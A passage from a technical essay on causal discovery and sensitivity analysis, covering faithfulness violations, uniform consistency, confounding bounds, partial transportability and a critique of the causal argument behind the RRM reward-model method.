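| No arrows | 1 | 1 |
| One arrow | 3 | 2 |
| Two arrows, chain or fork | 3 | 3 |
| Two arrows, collider | 3 | 1 |
| Three arrows | 1 | 6 |

Only four of the 25 graphs, the empty one and the three colliders, are alone in their equivalence class. For each of the other 21, an analyst who knew all the independences and could rely on faithfulness would still not know the direction of at least one arrow.

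Graphs that differ only in the direction of their arrows can produce the same joint distribution but imply different effects of an intervention. Suppose three standardised Gaussian variables have correlations of 0.5 between X and Z, 0.6 between Z and Y, and 0.3 between X and Y. The chain X → Z → Y, the fork X ← Z → Y and the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y can all produce this distribution. Raising X by one unit raises Y by 0.3 in the first graph and has no effect on Y in the other two.

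The amount of ambiguity depends on the graph. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) generated random graphs with 50 variables and found that their equivalence classes were small, whereas a chain of 50 variables belongs to a class of 50 graphs. Stronger assumptions can also remove the ambiguity. If all effects are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and there are no latent confounders, the joint distribution determines every arrow. Kugler and colleagues object that such assumptions are often untestable and that researchers choose between them largely by convention.

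### Two kinds of consistency

Some questions have the same answer for every graph in a class, and for these more data should help. Let a test of the hypothesis that X has no effect on Y return "no effect", "effect" or "no conclusion". The test is pointwise consistent if, for every distribution P that the assumptions permit,

Pr(wrong answer from n samples of P) → 0 as n grows.

It is uniformly consistent if the worst case over all permitted distributions also vanishes:

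sup over P of Pr(wrong answer from n samples of P) → 0 as n grows.

When the wrong answer is "no effect", the worst case covers only effects of at least some size δ, since no test can detect arbitrarily small ones. Uniform consistency lets an analyst say, for example, that 10,000 samples keep the error probability below 5% for every effect of at least 0.2. With pointwise consistency alone, the necessary sample size depends on P, which the analyst does not know.

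Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, proved that inference from the Markov condition and faithfulness offers only the weaker promise. Two of the four authors, Scheines and Spirtes, had helped to develop the methods in question. Their main results are these:

- If the time order is known but X and Y may have a latent common cause, there are pointwise consistent tests of whether X affects Y, but no uniformly consistent ones.
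- If the time order is unknown, the same is true of tests for the size of an effect, even when there are no latent confounders.
- In linear Gaussian models with possible latent confounders, measuring additional variables does not help, whichever variables they are.
- With possible latent confounders, no confidence interval for the effect is both valid and certain to exclude false values eventually.

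These results cover every procedure that reaches a conclusion, including Bayesian tests and model-selection scores. They do not apply to randomised experiments, because random assignment removes every arrow into X. The difference in outcomes between the groups is then the causal effect, and ordinary statistics can bound the error.

Measuring all the confounders is a less reliable solution. Robins and colleagues note that if the measured confounders are continuous or take many values, uniformly consistent tests again do not exist without further assumptions, such as that the outcome varies smoothly with the confounder. A language model's prompt is a potential confounder of this kind, because any dataset can include only a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

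### Near-cancellation

The proof depends on distributions that satisfy faithfulness but almost violate it. In the earlier example, X raises Y by 0.5, Y raises Z by 0.8, and X lowers Z directly by 0.4, so X and Z are uncorrelated. If the direct effect is −0.37 instead, the correlation is 0.4 − 0.37 = 0.03, and faithfulness holds. But with 1,000 samples, a sample correlation has to reach about 0.06 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the test will miss this one about five times in six.

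An analyst who does not know the order of the variables will then usually choose the rival graph described earlier, in which X and Z are unrelated causes of Y, even though no arrow in the true graph is weak.

Collecting more data does not guarantee that a weak correlation will be detected. About 8,700 samples give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.03. But if the direct effect is −0.399, the correlation is 0.001, and the same chance of detection requires about 7.8 million samples. For any sample size, some direct effects make the correlation too small to detect reliably, and the analyst cannot tell whether the true effect is one of them.

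Knowing the time order would solve the problem here. The analyst could regress Z on X and Y, and with 1,000 samples the coefficient of −0.37 would lie about 14 standard errors from zero. Time order isn't enough if the common cause is unmeasured. Robins and colleagues consider smoking X, disease Y and an unmeasured factor Z, with all three variables standardised:

X = 0.9Z + noise
Y = 0.72X − 0.8Z + noise

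The correlation between smoking and the disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. If the effect of smoking were 0.75, the correlation would be 0.03 and the distribution would be faithful. A study of 1,000 people would probably not detect that correlation, even though each additional standard deviation of smoking worsens the disease by 0.75 standard deviations.

A Bayesian might reply that such coincidences are improbable and must become more exact as the sample grows. Robins and colleagues accept this for an analyst who gives each graph a fixed positive probability and spreads belief smoothly over its coefficients, in which case the posterior converges to the right answer. But if the analyst thinks unconfounded relationships are very rare relative to the sample size, the posterior odds never become decisive. The conclusion depends on a prior belief about confounding that does not come from the data.

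### How common near-violations are

Defenders of faithfulness rely on the fact that exact violations have measure zero. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, asked how much room the near-violations take up. They used linear Gaussian models with noise of variance 1 and drew each coefficient uniformly from −1 to 1. A model is λ-strong-faithful if every correlation or partial correlation that the graph does not force to be zero exceeds λ in absolute value. (A partial correlation is the correlation that remains after other variables are held fixed.)

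Each exact violation is a surface in the space of coefficients. Three variables with all three arrows present already give six such surfaces. A surface has no volume, but the region within a small distance of it does, and in larger graphs the surfaces are numerous and strongly curved. For three families of graphs over p variables, Uhler and colleagues proved that the share of coefficient settings that violate λ-strong-faithfulness is at least

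1 − (1 − λ)^m,

where m is

- p − 1 for a tree with all arrows leading away from the root;
- p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2 for a graph that forms a single ring when the directions of its arrows are ignored;
- (p − 2)(2^(p−3) + 1) for a graph in which one cause affects one outcome through p − 2 separate intermediate variables.

For ten variables, m is 9, 46 and 1,032 respectively. The table gives the resulting bounds and the proportions that Uhler and colleagues found by simulating random graphs. At each sample size listed, a correlation of λ just reaches statistical significance.

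| Graph over ten variables | λ = 0.1 (about 400 samples) | λ = 0.01 (about 40,000) | λ = 0.001 (about 4 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, lower bound | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| Single ring, lower bound | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.045 |
| Eight parallel routes, lower bound | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Random, two neighbours per variable on average, simulated | nearly 1 | about 0.9 | about 0.7 |

The simulated proportions rose further in denser and larger graphs. Weak arrows are only part of the explanation. When Uhler and colleagues kept all coefficients at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 away from zero, violations became much rarer in trees but remained about as common in graphs with many parallel routes. With more routes, there are more ways for their effects to offset each other.

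These proportions overstate the practical danger in one respect. A graph over ten variables has 45 pairs and 256 conditioning sets for each pair, which makes 11,520 correlations. A model counts as a violation if even one correlation that should be visible is too small. A figure of 0.9 therefore means that 90% of models have at least one such correlation, not that 90% of the arrows in a learned graph are wrong. But the proportions fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues considered just the correlations that the PC algorithm needs to be large, which are those between directly connected variables, with limited conditioning sets. The proportions also depend on the choice of a uniform distribution for the coefficients. Uhler and colleagues note that a distribution with more weight near zero would make violations more common, while one with more weight near −1 and 1 would make them rarer.

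### Systems that cancel on purpose

Drawing coefficients at random is a poor model of a system that somebody designed, or that evolved, to keep a quantity steady. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Richard Kennaway studies control systems such as thermostats. The weather D and the heating O together determine the room temperature P, and the thermostat adjusts the heating according to the gap between P and a target R:

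P = O + D
rate of change of O = k(R − P)

If the thermostat works well, the temperature hardly changes, so it gives almost no information about either the weather or the heating. The heating closely follows the weather. Kennaway simulated a controller of this form for 1,000 seconds with a fixed target and a randomly varying disturbance, D. The controller's output, O, had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled variable, P, and D had a correlation of 0.043 with P. Both were indistinguishable from zero, even though O and D are the direct causes of P. The correlation between D and O was −0.999, although D influences O only through P.

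The near-zero correlations persist when the parameters change, provided that the controller still works, so they do not depend on a particular choice of coefficients. More data of the same kind does not remove them either. The measure-zero argument therefore does not apply to such systems. Simple experiments can also mislead. Someone who opens a window and finds that the temperature stays the same might infer that windows do not affect temperature, when the thermostat has compensated.

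The example is a limited objection to causal graphs. Temperature and heating influence each other, so an acyclic graph can represent the system only if it has a separate copy of each variable for each moment. The missing dependence can also reappear in measurements taken quickly enough to capture the controller's response, as Kennaway points out for a related electrical example. The example does show that a dataset recorded at the wrong time scale can be systematically unfaithful.

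Andersen (2013) argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that evolved systems are highly likely to violate faithfulness because they contain mechanisms that maintain equilibrium. Even an inexact violation causes the same problems for inference. Andersen adds that the danger is greatest when researchers use probabilities to find the graph, because those who already know the graph can design an experiment that exposes the hidden link. A training penalty on correlation can create the same problem.

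### Detectable violations and weaker conditions

Causal discovery researchers have responded by weakening the faithfulness assumption. One approach divides it into parts, including adjacency faithfulness and orientation faithfulness. Orientation faithfulness applies to triples X – Y – Z in which no edge joins X and Z, and it ensures that the independences are enough to determine whether Y is a collider.

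*Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008), by Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes, points out that part of faithfulness is testable. For example, in the chain X → Y → Z, Y might have three states, with X affecting only whether Y is in state 0 or state 1, and Z depending only on whether Y is in state 2. X and Z are then independent, both marginally and given Y. Under orientation faithfulness, the first independence implies that Y is a collider and the second implies that it is not. An algorithm that checks for both can leave the edges undirected and avoid an error. Zhang and Spirtes found that this kind of caution also makes standard procedures more robust when faithfulness does hold.

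This check misses the cancellation example because all three variables are joined to each other. Such triangles need an assumption about size. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes 2012, dating from a 2003 conference) proposes that every partial correlation between two variables should be at least k times the direct effect between them, for some fixed k > 0, or in the paper's words, "small correlation means small effect". With this assumption and no latent confounders, uniformly consistent tests exist if they are allowed to return "no conclusion" sometimes.

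Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, require a limit of this kind only within triangles. This demands less than strong faithfulness because it permits arbitrarily weak arrows, but the analyst still has to assume a value for k. In the near-cancellation example, the correlation is 0.03 and the direct effect is 0.37 in size, a ratio of 0.08. Assuming k = 0.1 rules this case out and assuming k = 0.05 allows it, and the data cannot show which assumption is right.

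Zhao examined confidence intervals that must be valid for every model k-triangle faithfulness permits. Suppose that X affects Y directly by 0.3, that X and Z have a correlation of 0.5, and that Z affects Y by 0.4. If Z causes X, the effect of X on Y is 0.3. If X causes Z, the effect is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. A further variable W that causes X can show which direction is right, because W is correlated with Z only if X causes Z. If the arrow from W to X is very weak, this evidence disappears, and a valid interval must cover the range from 0.3 to 0.5 however large the sample. Zhao calls such a weak arrow malignant. A weak link between X and Z would be benign, since with a correlation of 0.02 the two possible effects are 0.3 and 0.308.

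An analyst can do much better if allowed to report a set with a gap in it. Zhao proves that the union of the ordinary intervals for all the candidate graphs is valid, and that its total length is at most a bounded multiple of the length of the interval for the known graph. In the example, the union would consist of a short interval around 0.3 and another around 0.5. The result requires a complete list of the pairs of variables that might be directly connected, and it applies to linear Gaussian models.

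Other relaxations deal with independence that does not come from cancelling averages. Marx and colleagues introduced a weaker condition to handle the exclusive-or example of the two coins. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) gives a counterexample to that condition too, a parity function whose dependence appears only when more inputs are considered together, though it says such relationships may be rare in nature. Each relaxation lets a method handle more systems, but a more complicated system can always fall outside its range.

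Sometimes the data contain evidence of dependence that a test is too crude to detect. Kugler and colleagues give an example in which X₂ = X₁ + N₂ and X₃ = 2X₁ − X₂ + N₃, where X₁ and the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. The covariance of X₂ and X₃ is zero. But if the noise is not Gaussian, X₂ and X₃ are still dependent, and a method that uses more than correlations could detect this. A claim of independence based only on a correlation coefficient therefore needs an additional assumption.

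Caution can also reduce false claims. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (2026) describes a conservative version of the PC algorithm. On simulated data from unfaithful models, it made essentially no false discoveries, while three standard algorithms made errors. On 10,000 samples from a laboratory light tunnel with 11 variables and a known causal graph, it was competitive with the standard methods.

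### Discovery from interventions

If cancellation hides an effect, an experimenter can reveal it by breaking one of the routes. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) builds a method on this idea. In the paper's example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, and the two effects cancel. Knocking out A changes B but not C, and knocking out B changes C. Because A affects B and B affects C, the method treats A as a possible cause of C. The experimenter then knocks out A while B is still knocked out. C now changes, which reveals the direct arrow from A to C.

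The method assumes that an intervention has a visible effect on any variable that only one route leads to. In linear models, this requires each coefficient to be at least λ in size but does not restrict sums or products of coefficients. The share of coefficient settings that violate the assumption is therefore at most λ times the number of arrows. For a ten-variable graph with ten arrows and λ = 0.01, that share is at most 10%, compared with the roughly 90% that Uhler and colleagues found violated strong faithfulness in random graphs of similar density.

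Mazaheri and colleagues tested the method on 30 random graphs with ten variables and about 25 arrows each, using 1,000 samples per intervention. When the interventions were strong and could hold any number of variables fixed, the learned graphs differed from the true ones by about four arrows on average. In tests with deliberate cancellation, the two rival methods got 15 to 19 arrows wrong, while the new method recovered most of the structure. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the rivals had only single-variable interventions and the new method could trigger further experiments. The new method lost its advantage when the interventions were weak, shifting a variable by one standard deviation of the noise.

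The number of interventions the method needs grows with the square of the number of variables, and some interventions may have to control nearly all the variables at once. The method also assumes no latent confounders, and Mazaheri and colleagues leave cancellation due to latent confounders to future work. It suits systems whose parts an experimenter can set at will, which is possible with parts of a computer program but not with the reasons for a human rater's preference.

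### How discovery methods perform when assumptions fail

The theorems concern worst cases, and typical performance can be much better. Yi and colleagues ran more than 70,000 experiments on over 2,400 synthetic datasets, covering eight kinds of violated assumption, including latent confounders, measurement error and unfaithfulness. Differentiable methods, which search for a graph by gradient descent, were robust in every scenario except one, doing badly when the variables were rescaled to have the same variance.

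In simulated data, each variable usually inherits the variation of its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to increase along the arrows of the graph. Kugler and colleagues describe an algorithm that uses this pattern by sorting the variables by variance and then running regressions. In real data, variance depends on the units of measurement, and changing from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 10,000 without changing what causes what. Good results on simulated data are therefore doubtful if they disappear after rescaling, because the method may be relying on how the benchmark was made.

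Kugler and colleagues also show that a benchmark with only one type of graph can give a misleading ranking of algorithms. They compared two algorithms on 50-variable linear models with non-Gaussian noise and 1,000 samples. DirectLiNGAM is designed for these conditions, while FLOP was designed for Gaussian noise and aims only to find the equivalence class. FLOP was still more accurate on random graphs. On chains, where the class has 50 members, DirectLiNGAM was more accurate because FLOP found the right connections but guessed their directions.

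*TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, reports about 30 million runs of ten methods for time series. It tests 33 kinds of violation at increasing levels of severity, so the results can show a gradual decline in accuracy rather than only a pass or a fail. For faithfulness, each step brings the effects along two routes closer to cancelling out or shrinks effects towards zero. For confounding, each step raises the probability that variables share a hidden cause. The methods differed in which violations they tolerated, and combining several methods could improve robustness.

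Such results justify using discovery methods to suggest graphs, especially when several methods with different weaknesses agree. But they do not supply the missing error bound, because they are averages over many simulated cases, and a developer with one real system does not know which of those cases it resembles.

### Graphs drawn by hand

Most papers that derive safety properties from a causal graph use a graph their authors drew rather than one learned from data. Drawing the graph makes a discovery algorithm unnecessary. It can also supply the time order, which removes the faithfulness problem when every common cause is measured. Each possible arrow then corresponds to a regression coefficient, as in the example where the effect of −0.37 was easy to find.

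Whoever draws the graph must then know what the algorithm could not learn. Leaving out an arrow assumes that one variable has no direct effect on another, and leaving out a common cause assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both. Data can contradict some of these assumptions, but only where the graph implies an independence and the data depart from it by enough to detect. When there is a latent confounder, Robins and colleagues' result applies even if the time order is known. A developer who draws response length and the preference label without a hidden common cause therefore needs to know how the prompts were collected, who rated the answers and what those people were responding to.

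## The middle view: report bounds instead of guarantees

A developer who cannot rule out a hidden common cause can still ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a middle position between trusting a causal graph and discarding it. The analyst keeps the graph, lets its doubtful parts vary within stated limits, and reports the resulting range. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe a common failure of causal inference in which researchers assume, without enough justification or an adequate sensitivity analysis, that they have measured every relevant confounder.

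### Cornfield's argument about smoking

Sensitivity analysis computes how much a conclusion changes as the assumed strength of a latent confounder grows. It goes back to the dispute over smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s. Cigarette smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, but the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic disposition might cause both smoking and cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 with an argument that the epidemiology guidelines *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* cite as a famous example of this kind of analysis.

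Suppose that smoking is harmless and that some other factor multiplies the risk of cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have this factor, the relative risk of smokers is

[1 + (r − 1)p₁] / [1 + (r − 1)p₀].

This ratio is always smaller than p₁/p₀ and never larger than r. To produce a relative risk of 9, the factor must therefore be more than nine times as common among smokers and must multiply the risk by at least nine. A factor can meet both conditions and still fall short. For example, one that multiplies the risk by 20 and occurs in 60% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers produces a relative risk of only 6.4. Anyone who proposes a confounder has to find one of this strength, although the argument does not prove that smoking causes cancer.

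Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele generalised the argument in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). If a is the risk ratio between the exposure and the confounder, and c is the risk ratio between the confounder and the outcome, confounding alone can produce a relative risk of at most ac/(a + c − 1). If a and c are equal, both must be about 17.5 to produce a relative risk of 9. Researchers call this number the E-value. *Secondhand smoke exposure and current tobacco and/or nicotine use among adolescents*, a study of Kenya and Nigeria, reports a relative risk of 2.26 and an E-value of 3.95. Its main model could not include smoking by friends, which might explain the association if its risk ratios with exposure and use were both that large. For Kenya alone, the confidence interval already included no association, so no confounder was needed to explain the result away.

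*The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to fairness and describes its general logic. The analyst fixes the strength of the confounder, estimates the effect at that strength, and repeats this at other strengths until the effect is indistinguishable from zero. An expert then judges whether a confounder that strong is plausible. The analyst does not try to learn the confounder's strength from the data, because the data do not identify it.

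### A worked example with a slope

Let X be the length of a response, Y the rating it receives, and U an unmeasured common cause, such as the effort that went into writing it. X and U are standardised, and

X = dU + noise
Y = bX + gU + noise.

A regression of Y on X finds a slope of b + gd. If the observed slope is 0.30, the true effect of length is

b = 0.30 − gd.

The data cannot separate b from gd, but a limit on g and d also limits b. If neither exceeds 0.4 in size, gd lies between −0.16 and 0.16, so the true slope b lies between 0.14 and 0.46.

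| Largest size allowed for g and d | Range for the true slope |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 to 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 to 0.46 |
| 0.55 | 0.00 to 0.60 |
| 0.7 | −0.19 to 0.79 |

Reaching zero takes effects of about 0.55 each, since 0.55² is about 0.30. A confounder with d = 0.4 would need g = 0.75.

The table ignores sampling error. If Y is also standardised, the observed slope from 1,000 responses has a margin of error of about 0.06, which widens the range for a limit of 0.4 from 0.14–0.46 to 0.08–0.52. A million responses would remove nearly all of that margin, but the original range would remain.

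*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes a popular summary of such tables, Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value. For a confounder that explains equal shares of the remaining variation in the cause and in the outcome, this value is the smallest share that would reduce the estimate to zero. With a correlation of 0.30 and no other variables, it is about 27%.

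Most of these safety claims assert that an effect is absent, so the relevant observation is a slope of zero. If we assume faithfulness, that slope means length has no effect. Sensitivity analysis with a limit of 0.4 on each of the confounder's effects instead gives a range of −0.16 to 0.16, because a real effect and a confounder could cancel. That limit would have excluded the smoking example from Robins and colleagues, where the confounder's effects were 0.9 and −0.8, while a limit of 0.9 would have included it. The weaker claim that the effect of length is at most 0.16 in size does not require faithfulness, but it does require a defensible limit.

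### Worst-case risk with unidentified coefficients

The same reasoning can bound a predictor's error in conditions nobody has observed. In partial identification, the data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range without fixing its value. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) applies this idea to linear models like those of anchor regression, in which the features shift and there may be a latent confounder. The training environments determine the causal coefficients only in the directions in which the features shifted during training.

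Suppose that there are two features, and that only X₁ shifted during training. Its causal coefficient turns out to be 0.6, while that of X₂ remains unknown. The analyst has to assume some limit on the overall size of the coefficients, because without one the worst-case error is infinite. If the squares of the two coefficients sum to at most 1, the coefficient of X₂ is at most √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 in size. When a model gives X₂ a weight w and deployment shifts X₂ by up to s, the new shift adds up to

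s²(0.8 + |w|)²

to the mean squared error. The worst case occurs when the true coefficient has the opposite sign to w. With s = 2 and w = 0.5, the added error is 6.76. A model that ignores X₂ still faces an added error of 2.56, because X₂ may affect the target in a way that the training data did not reveal.

The main theorem gives this worst-case error for any number of features. When the new shifts are large enough, the best linear predictor puts no weight on the new directions, and the theorem gives its exact worst-case error. When the shifts are small, the best predictor uses some of the information in those directions. In the example, if a weight of 0.5 on X₂ lowered the ordinary error by 0.3, that weight would be better than zero only for shifts smaller than about 0.53. Anchor regression protects against stronger versions of shifts seen in training, but in general its worst-case error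 grows faster than necessary when shifts come from new directions.

Kostin and colleagues also tested the method on single-cell gene-expression data. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data combined undisturbed cells with cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out. The test data contained varying proportions of cells with a different predictor gene knocked out. When all the test knockouts were of the same gene as in training, anchor regression and a related method did best. When some were new, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the predictor designed for partial identification did better than all three. Its advantage grew with the proportion of new knockouts. This is good evidence that the problem occurs outside simulations, although the theorem still requires linearity and does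 not allow shifts in the target's own mechanism or in the confounder.

### Partial transportability

The method in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses data from one or more source domains and a selection diagram, which is a causal graph that also marks the variables whose mechanisms may differ in the target domain. Double-headed arrows in the diagram show where latent confounders may be present. The method does not assume linearity or require a limit on the confounders' strength. For discrete variables, the main theorem gives an upper bound on a classifier's error in the target domain. The bound is tight, meaning that some model consistent with the diagram and the source data reaches it, so only further data or assumptions could lower it.

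The hard part is searching over every possible confounder. If X and Y are binary and X may affect Y, Y can respond in only four ways: always be 0, always be 1, copy X or reverse X. Any hidden influences simply determine the value of X and which of these four responses applies. Eight probabilities therefore describe every possible model, and confounding appears as a correlation between the value of X and the response. The bound is the largest error these probabilities can produce while matching the source data and the diagram. The search includes models in which effects cancel, so the bound does not depend on faithfulness.

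Jalaldoust and colleagues tested a neural-network version on coloured images of handwritten digits. The classifier had to decide whether a digit was at least five. In the two source domains, colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time, and the diagram allowed this relation to change in the target. To illustrate the bound, suppose a classifier errs on 5% of images whose colour agrees with the label and on 80% of the others. If colour agrees with the label in a proportion m of images, the classifier's error is 0.05m + 0.80(1 − m). This error is 12.5% and 20% in the source domains, but 80% in the worst target, where colour never agrees with the label.

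The estimated worst-case error was about 0.95 for ordinary training and 0.65 for invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across environments. Random guessing has an error of 0.5, and a classifier trained on grey images had 0.25. Jalaldoust and colleagues then alternated between finding the worst target domain and retraining the classifier on it, which also brought the worst-case error to about 0.25, the best achievable. They acknowledge that the comparison is not direct, because only their method received the diagram. The experiment shows how much a correct diagram can help, but this diagram was known to be correct because researchers had added the colours themselves. Jalaldoust and colleagues also say that text and images are hard to describe with such diagrams.

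### Predicting what an agent will do

Richens and Everitt's theorem on robust agents required knowledge of an agent's choices under a very wide range of interventions, but a safety evaluator usually has records from only a few environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks what such records imply about the agent's choices elsewhere. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to an internal causal model. It also assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. The evaluator sees the decisions, the circumstances and the outcomes, but not the model.

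In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and developers want to use it on patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a certain level. In the training data, 40% of patients had that level anyway. Among them, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond to treatment after taking the drug. Across all patients, the success rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0 for treatment 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8, so the evaluator cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

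More overlap between training and deployment can settle the question. If 80% of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure and responded in the same way, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 80% of cases and treatment 0 in at most 60%, so the evaluator could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove an exact condition for when an evaluator can rule out a decision this way. That guarantee would be useful if the decision were unsafe. The bounds are tighter when the evaluator has training records from several environments or knows that certain relationships are unconfounded.

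Relaxing the assumptions widens the bounds. If the agent's beliefs may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit on the advantage of treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.55. If the agent pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works, the limit is −0.64. If the agent knows only that some mechanism has changed, and not how, the advantage can be anything from −1 to 1, so past behaviour rules out nothing. These figures come from calculations for a small hypothetical system, not tests on a trained agent. The last result matters for language-model agents because developers often cannot specify how deployment will differ from testing.

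### Objections to bounds

The most obvious objection is that the limit on confounding is a judgement, as with the 0.4 in the slope example, which did not come from the data. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) reports an application in which one group of findings was clearly robust, but whether another group was robust depended on the cutoff the reader chose. The choice of measure also matters, and *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) notes that infinitely many robustness checks are possible. According to *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (2022), one such measure can indicate that only a strong confounder could reduce an effect to zero, even when a much weaker one could reverse its sign. This can happen when the adjusted estimate changes sign without passing through zero.

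This objection also applies to the guarantees that bounds would replace. A proof that assumes no latent confounders sets the limit at zero, and analysts cannot confirm that choice from the data either. If the limit is explicit, a critic can at least substitute another. Analysts can compare the limit with the effects of measured variables, although an unmeasured variable may be stronger than any of them. They also have to consider the combined effect of all the confounders. In the slope example, three independent confounders with effects of only 0.32 each could account for the whole observed slope.

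Bounds can also be too wide to use. *Long Story Short* (2021), which extends sensitivity analysis to machine-learning estimates, gives a price elasticity example with robustness values of only 1% to 2%, so slight errors in measuring income could plausibly overturn the result. Bounds that wide accurately reflect weak evidence, but they do not help a developer decide whether to deploy a system. Better data can narrow them. Randomly assigning X makes d equal to zero, which leaves only sampling error. The later paper by Kostin and colleagues shows that a few labelled examples from the new setting can help to choose between candidate predictors.

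The objection that the analysis still trusts the rest of the graph is harder to answer. Suppose the arrow between X and Y in the slope example points the other way, because writers who receive good ratings go on to write longer responses. The true effect of length on ratings could then be zero, which is outside the range from 0.14 to 0.46. Likewise, the bounds of Jalaldoust and colleagues can fail if a mechanism marked as stable in the diagram changes. An analyst can vary the arrows too and report the union of the results, as Zhao did for confidence intervals, which in this example would add zero to the original range. But the list of candidate graphs may be incomplete, and each graph added tends to widen the bounds.

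### What a safety claim would have to report

A claim about response length in this form would need to contain:

- **The quantity and the population**, such as the change in rating per standard deviation of length on a named set of prompts. "The model ignores length" is too vague to bound.
- **The graph**, with a reason for each arrow or common cause that it leaves out.
- **The limit on latent confounding**, for all unmeasured causes together, and the evidence for it.
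- **The range**, including sampling error, and the strength of confounding at which the claim would fail.
- **The shifts covered**, with a note of which ones occurred in the training data.

Suppose a developer finds a slope of zero between rating and length in 1,000 responses, with both variables standardised. If unmeasured causes have effects of at most 0.4, the true slope is at most about 0.22 in either direction, allowing for sampling error. If their effects could be as large as 0.55, the bound rises to about 0.36. Whether 0.22 is small enough depends on how much response length will change. If training a language model on these ratings made its responses three standard deviations longer, and the effect stayed linear, length alone could change the average rating by up to 0.66 standard deviations.

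## Do assumed sufficient statistics and faithfulness hold for features of text?

Bounds on confounding still take the graph's variables as given, which is a substantial assumption when the variables are features of a text. A good test case is the proposition about artifacts and preference labels from RRM, a method developed by Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Later papers on reward models use RRM as a standard baseline.

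### The graph, the extra examples and the two propositions

The graph has six variables: the prompt X, the responses Y₁ and Y₂, a quality signal S, an artifact signal A and the label C. S measures how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt than the other, while A does not depend on the prompt. Arrows run from X, Y₁ and Y₂ to S, from Y₁ and Y₂ to A, and from S to C. The question is whether there is also an arrow from A to C. Liu and colleagues assume faithfulness and that C depends only on S and possibly A.

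If there is no arrow from A to C, d-separation implies that A is independent of C given both responses, and that A is independent of C given S.

To make the extra examples, the method takes the chosen and rejected responses for a prompt and adds the chosen and rejected responses from two other examples picked at random. These six responses form 15 pairs, one of which is the original. In eight pairs, only one response belongs to the prompt, and the method labels that response the winner, even if raters rejected it in the original comparison. In the other six, neither response belongs to the prompt, and the method labels the pair a tie. For example, if the prompt asks for a pancake recipe, an excellent essay on the French Revolution loses to a mediocre recipe and ties with any other off-topic response.

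According to Proposition 3.1, ordinary preference data cannot always show whether the arrow from A to C exists. According to Proposition 3.2, the arrow does not exist if the reward model trains on the original and extra examples together. The proof of 3.2 is by contradiction. Such an arrow would make both independences fail, but the extra examples satisfy them.

### An independence that holds with or without the arrow

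Suppose A is the difference in length between two responses, one of 300 words and one of 120. Once both texts are fixed, A is 180 words regardless of the prompt or what the raters do. A constant is independent of everything, so A is independent of C given the two responses, even if raters choose by length alone. The first independence therefore cannot show that the arrow is missing.

Under faithfulness, an arrow from A to C requires the two to be dependent whichever other variables are held fixed. If A is a function of the responses, no data can meet this requirement, because holding the responses fixed makes A constant. Assuming faithfulness therefore rules out the arrow regardless of the data. The same problem arises for the quality signal S, which is a function of the prompt and the two responses. Holding all three fixed makes S constant and therefore independent of the label C. Both versions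 of the graph have an arrow from S to C, so the data are unfaithful to both.

*On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same kind, in which two variables determine a third, which influences a fourth. In the RRM proof, the two responses likewise determine A, and A may influence C. The paper also describes a weaker assumption, due to Clark Glymour, which exempts two kinds of independence from faithfulness. An independence is exempt if the variables held fixed determine one of the two variables being tested, or if they determine another set of variables that separates the two. The first independence in the RRM proof is exempt for the first reason, so under Glymour's assumption it is not evidence about the arrow.

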